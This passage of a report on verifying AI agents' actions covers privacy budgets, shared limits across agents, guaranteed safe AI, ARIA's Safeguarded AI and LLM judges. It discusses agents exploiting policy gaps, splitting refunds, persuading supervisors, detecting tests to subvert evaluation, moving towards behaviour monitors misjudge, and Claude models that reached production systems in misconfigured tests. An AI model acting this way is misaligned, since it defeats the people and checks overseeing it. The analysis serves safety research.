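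Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to the answers. A method of answering is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of answers S,

> P(the answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the answer from D′ is in S)

The definition compares what happens with two databases, so no single run can show whether the method satisfies it. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. For a count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 here. Answers near 312 and 311 then reveal very little about Ann.

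If the agent answers ten such questions, the factors multiply, giving at most (e^0.1)^10 = e^1.0, or about 2.72. Ten queries at 0.1 each therefore have a total privacy loss of at most 1.0, even if the person chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A shop that sets a privacy budget of 1.0 can have its checker add up the losses and refuse the eleventh question. The checker only has to add while the agent is running, because the comparison between databases is done once, in the proof about the noise.

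This protection also affects honest users. The answers they get are less accurate, and once they have used up the budget, they can ask no more questions about the same data. A smaller ε for each question makes the budget last longer but adds more noise to each answer.

### Sessions, accounts and agents

All these defences depend on adding up the requests that come from the same person, which the checker may be unable to identify. If it keeps a separate total for each session, the total starts again at zero in the next one. A weekly limit of $300 per account lets a person with four accounts receive $1,200. The shop could count refunds by delivery address, but then everyone in a student residence would share one limit.

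Harm can also build up across several agents. If eleven agents keep separate records and each sends the same customer one $90 refund, each record shows only $90, but the shop has paid out $990. Similarly, two agents with separate privacy budgets of 1.0 for the same data can together use up 2.0 if someone combines their answers.

A shared total solves this only if the agents cannot update it at the same time. Suppose a customer has received $210 and two agents each propose a $90 refund. Both read the total, find that $300 is within the limit, and pay, which brings the total to $390. The proofs in *Agenra* assume that calls happen one at a time, so a shop that relied on them would have to make its agents take turns.

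Another approach is to check the result of an action instead of the steps that led to it. Wu and Gong's checker simulates each proposed action on a graph of the organization's data, then tests the outcome against seven conditions. A condition such as "no outsider can edit a public document" would catch the problem in the document skill whichever step came first, even if different agents took the steps. This works only if the graph includes every relevant permission and someone has thought of the condition.

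*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement, to reduce the risk of human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Osogami argues that people can screen out harmful single actions and that short combinations carry little more risk, but that nobody can be confident about thousands or millions of optimized actions. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, regulators could allow T. The limit is practical because it is easier to count actions than to observe the state of the world. However, sequence length is a poor guide to ordinary harms, since the airline's rule failed after two actions. A limit on each agent would also miss a long sequence divided among several agents.

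Some rules about several traces can't be checked with a running total. To find out whether customers' names affect their refunds, for example, the shop would have to compare past complaints or give the agent the same complaint again under a different name. Past complaints seldom differ only in the name. Repeating a complaint avoids that problem, but an LLM may answer differently the second time even if the name has no effect, so the shop would need many repetitions.

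## Does greater capability defeat verification?

A checker that works well on this year's agents may have to check much more capable ones next year. Some worry that written rules will be of little use against an agent that plans far better than the people who wrote them. Others argue that people need a proof against such an agent, because a proof holds whatever the agent thinks of.

### The pessimistic argument

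The worry rests on four premises:

- Every policy that leaves an agent useful has a gap between compliance and safety.
- A capable enough optimizer will find the gap and use it.
- What it does there will be severely harmful.
- Nothing else will stop it in time.

If all four premises are true, a capable enough agent will do severe harm while obeying a policy that its checker enforces perfectly. The argument depends on every premise, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think all four together are only about 41% likely. Harm could also come by another route, such as a person misusing the agent, so this figure doesn't estimate how safe the agent is.

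The main reason to expect a gap in every useful policy is Krentsel and colleagues' argument that nobody can certify the requirement and model gaps closed in an open world. Dantas and colleagues also found that no existing approach they compared did well on all five of their criteria: soundness, completeness, scalability, fidelity to real-world meaning, and how much of the agent's usefulness survives. But a strict enough policy can leave very little room for harm. For example, an agent that can only look up delivery dates has almost no gap to exploit. How far to believe that every useful policy has a gap therefore depends on how useful the agent has to be.

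Capability matters most for whether the agent finds the gap. SocioHack showed that a fairly small model can find many known loopholes in real regulations. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares hitting a gap by chance with aiming for one. In the paper, a gatekeeper has to decide whether a small program will ever perform a forbidden operation. A simple gatekeeper runs the program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if the operation hasn't occurred by then. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them.

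Pérez-Acle then generated programs aimed at particular gatekeepers. Each program computes what its gatekeeper will decide about it, then opens the safe if the gatekeeper would approve it and leaves the safe closed otherwise. Seven gatekeepers took shortcuts, such as running the program for half the time limit or searching its text for the forbidden operation, and each misjudged the program aimed at it under all eight time limits. The only gatekeeper that was always right ran the program for the whole limit.

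An agent at work usually isn't trying to defeat its checker, and will use a gap only if that helps with something it has learned or been told to pursue. In their failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an incentive in an idealized model doesn't show that a trained system will notice it or act on it. They accept that a more capable system can exploit a poor criterion in ways a weaker system would miss, but add that it may also find better legitimate solutions.

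Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to expect the harm to be severe, since their optimizer drives every omitted attribute to its floor. Against this, Sienicki and Sienicki derive a limit on how much an imperfect score can cost. Let S(p) be the score of a plan p and V(p) its real value to people, measured on the same scale, and suppose that for every available plan

> |S(p) − V(p)| ≤ ε

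The plan with the highest score is then at most 2ε worse than the best plan available, because the score can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. If the refund agent's score is never wrong by more than $5, its choice costs the shop at most $10 more than the best plan would, however many plans it compares.

But the condition has to hold for every plan the agent could choose, and people can check only some of them. A score might be accurate to within $5 on all the refunds the managers have looked at but wrong by $240 on store credit. Even then, the agent picks the plan with the best score, which may not be the most harmful one, so a gap can allow a disastrous plan that the agent never has a reason to choose.

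Most agents have other safeguards. The shop has supervisors, a bank that may query odd payments, and customers who complain. The pessimist can reply that a capable agent may get past these too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that a system might detect features that occur only in tests and use them to subvert the evaluation. Safeguards can also fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If both monitors are copies of the same LLM, the figure could be close to 10%.

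### What capability leaves intact

The optimistic argument starts from Moon and Varshney's containment theorem. The theorem holds for every possible sequence of actions, so a more capable agent can only pick a different sequence that the proof already covers. If the assumptions are true, the chance of an unapproved $240 refund is zero, however capable the agent is.

Few safeguards other than verification stay as effective when agents become more capable. A more capable agent or a more inventive user reaches cases that no tester tried. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. Human reviewers may not understand a plan that is much cleverer than any they could make. Good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. If all these safeguards weaken as agents improve,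 verification could be the only one that remains effective.

Greater capability may even make verification easier. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is routine, so people can have an AI system they don't trust search for a proof, then check the result with a small program. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), David Dalrymple says that a proof checker is much harder to reward-hack than a set of tests because a proof has to cover all cases.

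This advantage can disappear if the AI system also writes the statement it must prove. In Moon and Varshney's experiment, for example, the LLM wrote a rule that applied to nothing.

### Inside and outside the model

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different events. Once a rule has a sound proof, harm requires either a false assumption or a rule that allows the harm, so

> chance of harm ≤ chance that an assumption is false + chance of harm while the rule holds

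A more capable agent can raise both terms on the right, but it cannot weaken the proof itself. At the refund desk, the effect of greater capability varies from case to case.

| Event | What the proof says about it | Effect of a more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| The checker passes a $240 refund with no approval | Impossible if the assumptions hold | None |
| The agent pays a customer through a web browser | The proof assumes there is no such route | More likely to find one |
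| A memory fault creates a false approval | The proof assumes the memory works | None, unless the agent can cause faults |
| The agent splits $240 into three refunds of $80 | The rule allows it | More likely to think of it |
| The agent talks a supervisor into a bad $240 refund | The rule allows it | More persuasive |

The checker treats the supervisor's approval as a fact in the state, but the agent can try to obtain that approval. A very persuasive agent could get every refund it seeks approved, and each payment would satisfy the rule. For large sums, the rule relies on the supervisor to supply the judgment that the checker lacks, but the supervisor is also the safeguard most exposed to a clever agent.

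Better proofs wouldn't help with this. Moon and Varshney write that their approach scales with the design of the interface, not with the verification mechanism. Whether greater capability defeats verification depends on how much of the behaviour people fear can be described inside the model, and researchers disagree sharply about that.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want verification to cover far more of the world. They call a family of approaches with three parts "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

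They argue that society already demands this kind of assurance from aircraft and nuclear power plants, and cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Driving an autonomous car safely for a million miles is weaker evidence, because people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

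Dalrymple and colleagues include an earlier, 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in the same family. Its title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks).

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

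Hatfield-Dodds's example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that machines that make DNA should have to verify that each sequence is safe for humans. This would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The suggestion is easier to defend if the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by biologists. Verification then relies on the biologists' judgment instead of a theory of the human body, and the proof covers only whether the machine keeps to the list.

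A second defence is that a world model can be cautious without being exact. The shield for the water tank failed when the pipe delivered 3 litres a second, because its designers had assumed at most 2. If they had allowed for up to 3, the shield would have kept the valve shut above 90 litres instead of 93, and the tank would not have overflowed, though it would have been kept slightly emptier. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of deliberate overestimate wherever feasible.

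This approach works for the water tank because a cautious limit is still useful there. But it is hard to rule out much of what a customer might do after reading a persuasive message, so a checker that relied on a cautious limit would have to block nearly every message. Much of the disagreement is about how many important systems are like the tank. Power grids and supply chains are probably more like it than conversations are.

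Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a neural network with even a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools to verify usefully. This argument applies to attempts to prove that a model will behave well, but not to proofs about a checker at the agent's interface, which don't depend on the model's internals.

Another proposal is to use AI only to build verified tools and avoid agents altogether. Hatfield-Dodds thinks conventional software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification to be part of a broader portfolio of safety work, so the disagreement is mostly about how far people can rely on it.

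### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme, is the largest practical test of these ideas described in this report. Dalrymple directed it until Nora Ammann took over. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

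In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives up part of that hope. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software and models. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

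The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page says events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Open availability matters because a gatekeeper, however well verified, protects people only from agents that act through it. The proof offers no protection when someone downloads a dangerous model and runs it without a gatekeeper.

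The stated reasons were politics and the speed of progress, so none of this shows that the mathematics failed. Still, the programme has moved towards software, where critics and supporters disagree least because the relevant environment is much easier to describe than a city. Ammann cites an American programme, HACMS, in which verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle was that proofs took disproportionately more effort as systems grew, and AI could change that.

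Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce and more common, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to understand and audit. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. AI can help with all this, but how much depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

The programme ends in late 2027. In 2026 it was still inviting some teams to build verified security-critical components and others to attack such systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists active work at Oxford on certifying AI agents. The results should provide better evidence about verified software than about verified behaviour in the wider world.

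### Can anything contain a superintelligence?

Another argument for pessimism comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues conclude that containing an AI far more intelligent than any human is impossible in principle, even if people could state perfectly what counts as harm.

Like Harrison and colleagues' proof about access rights, this one relies on the halting problem, the impossible task of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a procedure that could decide whether any given program will harm people. One could give it a program with two steps:

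1. Run some computation T, cut off from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

The program reaches its second step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. The procedure for detecting harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They also define containment strictly. A control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act in every other case, so a strategy that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't qualify.

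*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers need to understand particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

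Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They grant that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be restricted in this way. Their argument seems to confuse what a machine can compute with what it can do. The refund agent could run any computation, including T, and the checker would never have to predict whether that computation stops. If the harmful second step is a call that the checker can recognize, the checker can block it when the agent attempts it.

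The theorem matters more when an agent writes programs that a gatekeeper must approve before they run, which is the case Pérez-Acle studies. The gatekeeper's rules can be of any length, but each approval needs finite evidence that a machine can check. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper can't certify it without proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Longer rules don't remove this limit, because any set of rules that approves only safe programs fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rules themselves.

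A gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program, however. Let O be the programs it is obliged to approve, P the programs that are safe, and A the ones it does approve. It does its job if

> O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper can approve everything it must and nothing unsafe whenever some checkable list A fits between the other two sets. Pérez-Acle's examples include the verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Setting a time limit makes every program checkable, but a gatekeeper that is always right has to run some programs for essentially the whole limit.

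The limits of computability therefore don't rule out safety, but they mean that strict gatekeepers reject some harmless programs. A capable agent whose best work is hard to verify may have much of it rejected. These rejections create pressure to loosen the rules. Pérez-Acle also notes that the forbidden operation in these theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm. CSER similarly concedes that a complex program can have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice.

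### From a gap to a catastrophe

An agent that exploits a gap may cause a nuisance, a scandal or a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a defect in a specification doesn't by itself establish an existential outcome, which they define as human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Someone who predicts such an outcome has to explain how the harm spreads, why people fail to stop it, and why they can't recover afterwards, with separate evidence for each step.

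Whether greater capability defeats verification depends largely on what the permitted actions can affect. The refund tool can affect the shop's money and little else, but an agent in charge of a DNA synthesis machine might need only one permitted action to do something terrible. A more capable agent can also do more with the same permitted action. For example, a very persuasive agent could use a messaging tool to change what thousands of people do, while a weak agent's messages might have little effect.

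Speed and scale determine how much harm builds up before anyone responds. For the refund agent, a rough limit is

> loss ≤ amount per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops it

With refunds of $100 and an hour's delay, an agent that sends one refund a minute loses the shop $6,000, and one that sends a refund every second loses it $360,000. If a thousand shops use the faster agent with the same flawed policy, and all are affected in the same hour, the total loss is $360 million, even though each refund is still $100.

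Even a loss of $360 million would not threaten civilization, partly because financial losses can often be reversed by freezing bank accounts or by court-ordered repayment. Other effects continue after the agent is switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki consider shutdown a good safeguard in many settings, such as when a model runs on known hardware, but it may not reverse what other people and systems have already done with the output. For example, switching off the refund agent wouldn't retract a false warning about kettles that newspapers had already printed.

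A local failure becomes much larger if other systems depend on what failed. Communications need electricity, and emergency services and food deliveries need communications. A failure that cuts communications also lasts longer, because it slows repair crews. Spare equipment and alternative suppliers can stop a failure from growing, unless they depend on the same network or AI model. Verified software may help, because a failure is less likely to start in or spread through a component that resists attack.

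Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe, C, from the chance of recovering from it or otherwise avoiding a permanent loss, Q:

> chance of an existential outcome = C × (1 − Q) + chance of reaching one without a catastrophe

If C is 1% and Q is 90%, both invented figures, the first part is 0.1%. They give no estimates of their own, and we can't determine C or Q from a gap in an action policy.

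The last term covers a slower route, in which people hand over one decision after another until they have no real influence left. Each transfer could comply with every policy in force, and there might be no accident for a monitor to detect. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this outcome would require people not only to delegate decisions but also to permanently lose any realistic way of taking them back.

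## Ways to narrow the gaps and what they cost

Whoever deploys an agent decides which actions it can take and how much each one can affect. They can also write better rules, watch for false assumptions and involve people in some decisions. These remedies narrow the requirement and model gaps but don't close them, and each has drawbacks.

| Remedy | Gap it narrows | Main cost | Effect on the proof |
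|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed actions with a small reach | Both | The agent can do less | None |
| Write rules about outcomes | Requirement | The checker needs more facts | It depends on a larger model |
| Add a purpose clause | Requirement | Wrong or inconsistent judgments | It can't cover whether the judgment is right |
| Monitor the assumptions | Model | False alarms and upkeep | None, but people learn sooner when it stops applying |
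| Have people approve irreversible actions | Both | Delay and human attention | It covers only whether someone approved |
| Revise the rules after deployment | Both | Some harm happens first | Someone has to redo it after each change |
| Search for loopholes before release | Requirement | Experts have to check the findings | Someone has to redo it after each patch |
| Train the agent to respect a rule's purpose | Neither, but the agent uses gaps less often | Training effort, with uncertain results | None, because the proof can't rely on it |

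### Fewer actions with a smaller reach

Whoever writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of every way to cause a forbidden effect, while writing a list of permitted actions only requires understanding the actions on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the security of the systems around coding agents. One of those papers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

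A short list of permitted actions helps most when each action can do little. The refund tool could be limited to refunding the card used for the purchase, up to the item's price. Permissions can also expire. Rashidi describes a system that grants a permission for one subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends, so an agent could refund an order only while the complaint about it was open. Such limits narrow the requirement gap by removing harmful traces that the rules would otherwise permit, without weakening the proof.

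Keeping everything else out of the agent's reach narrows the model gap. Krentsel and colleagues describe three incidents among 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. They reached the internet and entered three organizations' production systems, which they treated as part of the exercise. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking outgoing connections and access to production credentials would have contained these incidents and the Hugging Face break-in.

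Restricting an agent's actions can make it less useful. An agent that can only refund the original card, for example, can't help a customer whose card has expired. Good design can recover some of that usefulness. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers an LLM towards a permitted tool call as it writes the call. With GPT-5 as the agent, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tests covered only retail and airline tasks and measured compliance with the written rules, so they don't show that the rules were good.

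Narrow permissions also can't ensure that anyone wanted a permitted action. In one experiment that Rashidi reports, researchers removed the prompt's statement of what the agent was authorized to do, and Claude Code's rate of harmless but unrequested actions rose from 0% to 17.1%.

### Rules about outcomes instead of methods

The refund rule limits one method of giving money away. A rule about the outcome might instead be "No customer receives more than $100 in value for one order without approval." That rule would cover store credit, repeated small refunds and any method the managers haven't thought of.

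Krentsel and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without such a rule. A cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects may dump dirt on the floor and sweep it up again. If the points depended on how clean the floor was, this trick would earn nothing.

To enforce a rule about outcomes, the checker must predict the outcome. The shop would need a dollar value for store credit, a free replacement and an extended warranty, and a record of everything the customer has already received. Any of these can be wrong, so a rule that narrows the requirement gap may widen the model gap. Robotics researchers have the same difficulty. According to Wan and colleagues, checks on the final state of a task work well in simulation, where the exact position of every object is available, but a real robot has to estimate positions from its sensors.

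A check on the final state can also miss harm along the way. Wan and colleagues found that, across the benchmarks that test safety separately from success, robot policies that complete more tasks are not safer. A good outcome rule therefore has to cover what happens during the task, which requires still more facts.

### A purpose clause and someone to judge it

The managers could add a clause such as "Do not use permitted actions to give away large sums without supervision." This is a standard, like those tax courts apply, so a person or an LLM has to decide whether a proposed action breaks it.

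How much of the formal guarantee survives depends on the judge's powers. Let R(s, a) be true if the written rules permit action a in state s, and let J(s, a) be true if the judge accepts it. The checker can require both:

> allow a only if R(s, a) and J(s, a)

The judge can then block more actions but can't permit anything that R forbids, so the old proof still holds. A new proof can show that no action goes ahead without the judge's approval, but not that the judge's decisions are correct. If the managers also want the judge to grant sensible exceptions, the condition becomes "R or J", and the $100 limit is only as reliable as the judge.

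LLM judges have a mixed record. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the runs of seven agents were safe. Its verdicts matched the reference answers in 53% to 72% of cases, depending on the agent. In a test of whether judges could detect deceptive agents, accuracy was 78% to 85% when the agent had 7 billion parameters and 62% to 71% when it had 72 billion. Newer judges are probably better, but they will also face more capable agents. Adding judges helps less than one might expect because reviewers who work from the same incomplete documents tend to miss the same things, as Krentsel and colleagues point out.

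### Monitoring the proof's assumptions

A separate program can detect when one of a proof's assumptions becomes false, which the proof itself cannot do. Krentsel and colleagues propose a monitor for every important assumption that can be observed, with a response decided in advance, such as stopping the agent or returning to an earlier version. For example, the shop could compare the payment provider's hourly total with the checker's own. If the agent or anyone else sent money through a web browser, the totals would differ, showing that effect exclusivity had failed. A flow meter on the water tank would have revealed the faster inflow the first time the valve opened, perhaps long before the tank was nearly full.

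The evidence that monitoring works is encouraging but limited. Some flaws arise because an agent checks a file or web page and then acts after it has changed. Rashidi reports that a combination of measures, including monitoring for such changes, reduced these flaws from 12% to 8% of runs. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule soon. In autonomous driving, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning with no false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

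A monitor that learns from past runs can lose accuracy when the agent changes. Developers often calibrate a monitor on recorded runs, for example so that it wrongly flags at most 5% of good ones. Wan and colleagues explain that this limit holds only while later runs resemble the recorded ones. Training the agent against the monitor breaks this condition, because the agent moves towards behaviour the monitor misjudges.

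Assumptions that nobody has written down also have no monitors. Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding measurements from independent sources, because monitors based on the same documents as the rules may have the same omissions.

### Human approval for irreversible actions

A supervisor who sees a proposed action can take account of facts that are missing from both the rules and the model, so approval is one of the few remedies that work on a case nobody foresaw. But if the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take about 67 hours of work a day. If only 5% of the actions are irreversible, reviewing just those would take three hours and 20 minutes.

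Krentsel and colleagues suggest that, when nobody is available to settle an open question, the agent should take only actions that can be undone. Anything irreversible or visible to outsiders should wait for approval. They also suggest that the agent ask when a case is unlike any it has handled, such as the first refund of $1,000 or more after thousands of refunds below $100. Rashidi's review includes systems that make more actions reversible, one of which can restore an earlier state of the agent's working environment within milliseconds. Such a system can restore a deleted file but can't undo a message that a customer has already read, so an agent that mostly writes to people would need approval for most of its work.

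Approval also loses value when people give it out of habit. Rashidi cites a study of deployed systems that found users caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. Krentsel and colleagues add that automating routine cases deprives people of the practice they need for hard ones. As a partial remedy, they mention asking supervisors for their own judgment before showing them the agent's recommendation.

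### The outer revision loop

The inner loop of software development, in which an agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it, can't correct the requirements or the model. Krentsel and colleagues therefore add an outer loop, which starts when new evidence casts doubt on the system. The people responsible then take five steps:

1. They preserve the evidence needed to reproduce what happened.
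2. They work out whether the fault was in the program, the requirements, the model, the evaluator or a safeguard.
3. They revise whatever was at fault.
4. They run the inner loop again.
5. They release the new version gradually, with limits on exposure, conditions for stopping and a tested way back.

The repair depends on the diagnosis. Suppose the shop discovers that its agent has been avoiding supervisors by issuing store credit. Reprimanding the agent or correcting one customer's account would leave the requirement gap open, so the managers have to change the rule and prove again that the checker enforces it. If the agent instead confused pounds with dollars, the rule can stay, but the model needs a currency field.

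For the gradual release, Krentsel and colleagues suggest replaying old cases through the new version, then running it alongside the live system without letting it affect anyone, then trying it on a small group of users. At the refund desk, a new rule that would have blocked half of last month's legitimate refunds would fail the replay before it affected any customer.

The loop's weakness is that people often learn from it only after harm has happened. Gradual release keeps the early harm small for refunds, but it doesn't protect against an agent that could do something catastrophic on its first day.

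Another drawback is upkeep. Krentsel and colleagues want each failure to produce a "lesson", a rule that links a class of failures to a fix. They warn that the expert systems of earlier decades, which stored human knowledge as explicit rules, became inconsistent and expensive to maintain. A lesson can also remain in place after the reason for it is gone. If engineers double a time limit because another service is slow, somebody has to remember to undo this when the service is repaired.

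Krentsel and colleagues also expect each further gap to take more effort to find, since the common ones are found first. A storage agent might learn to delete files properly but overlook whether they should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. The outer loop combines practices engineers have used for decades, but they present it as a design and a research agenda. They haven't measured how well the whole loop works for AI agents.

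### Searching for loopholes before release

Using an optimizer to search the rules for gaps first can prevent some of the harm. Liu and colleagues recommend this for regulations, based on their SocioHack results. A company could do the same with an action policy by rewarding a model for high scores in a simulation of the agent's work and having experts examine its highest-scoring plans. The experts are necessary because, as Liu and colleagues stress, such a search produces hypotheses, not legal advice.

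Finding loopholes is easier than getting rid of them. A patch may leave the underlying mechanism intact, as many did in SocioHack, and it can also create a loophole of its own, such as an exception with a badly worded condition. Suppose a policy starts with ten loopholes, and each patch closes one and opens r new ones on average. The expected number of patches is then

> 10 / (1 − r)

The expected number of patches is 20 for r = 0.5 and 100 for r = 0.9, and it is infinite if r is 1 or more. Patches that address the mechanism, for example by limiting the total value a customer receives, should keep r low. Patches that forbid one plan at a time may not, and they make the policy longer and harder to check by eye.

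Even when a search stops finding exploits, a stronger agent may find some that the search missed. The lack of new exploits is more reassuring if the search used a model at least as capable as the agent and had far more attempts than the agent will get.

### Judges the agent has not trained against

An agent trained to please one judge may learn that judge's mistakes. Wan and colleagues propose a test for this in robotics. The developers score the robot's behaviour with the judge used in training and again with a panel of judges that played no part in it. They do this at the start and end of training and compare the gains:

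> share of the gain that is real = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training judge

If the refund agent's score rises from 60 to 90 according to its training judge but only from 60 to 66 according to the panel, the share is 6/30, or 20%. A share near 100% suggests real improvement, and a negative share means the agent got worse while its training score rose. Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting how many of the runs that pass the training judge fail the panel.

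Nobody has yet run this test on robots. The supporting evidence comes from language models. One study found that training against a weak judge produced gains that an independent panel did not confirm, and that the difference grew as training continued. For software, Krentsel and colleagues similarly recommend keeping some test inputs out of development until the final evaluation.

The panel reveals an exploit but doesn't repair the rule that allowed it. Developers can also easily make the panel unreliable by repeatedly choosing the version of the agent it rates highest, because they are then optimizing against the panel as well. If all the judges share a blind spot, the test can confirm a gain that people would reject.

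### From ordinary language to formal rules

People discuss purposes, exceptions and lessons in ordinary language, but a formal checker needs a formula. Translating one into the other is the bottleneck that Dantas and colleagues identified. On Planetarium, the benchmark behind their figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid formulas in the planning language PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

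For example, "A refund above $100 needs a supervisor's approval" could become a valid formula that requires an approval at some point in the trace. The checker would then not block an unapproved refund, because the approval could still come later.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do much better on this benchmark. Help from people also affects accuracy. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report accuracy between 44.4% and 86.11%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. But a company can't measure translation errors in the same way for a new policy, because it doesn't have a benchmark's correct answers to compare against.

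Dantas and colleagues also rated the certainty of the field's nine main findings using GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from "very low" to "high". They rated none high and two moderate. The two moderate findings are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that LLMs produce grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time. They rated the other seven very low, meaning the true figure probably differs substantially from the published one. These seven include the PDDL percentages, the verifier tax, ProbGuard's early warnings and the perfect compliance of systems such as Agent-C. Most rest on a single study in a narrow setting. The ratings are generous in one respect, because Dantas and colleagues started every finding at "high", while the usual GRADE guidelines would start this kind of evidence at "low".

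### FormalJudge

Zhou and colleagues built FormalJudge to automate the translation. It judges a finished run in four steps:

1. An LLM breaks the user's request into small factual questions about the run.
2. Ordinary code reads the facts it can find in structured data, such as prices and dates, and an LLM answers the remaining questions.
3. The system writes a Dafny program that combines the facts into requirements.
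4. A solver determines whether the requirements hold.

In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the solver rejects the run. An LLM judge that weighs everything at once might overlook the date.

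FormalJudge outperformed LLM judges by an average of 16.6% across three benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its LLM, its accuracy was 72% to 84% on general safety, 64% to 82% on following users' constraints, and 90% to 97% on detecting deception. When Claude Opus 4.5 used FormalJudge's feedback on failed requirements to revise its own work, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, improved from 30.8% to 49.4%.

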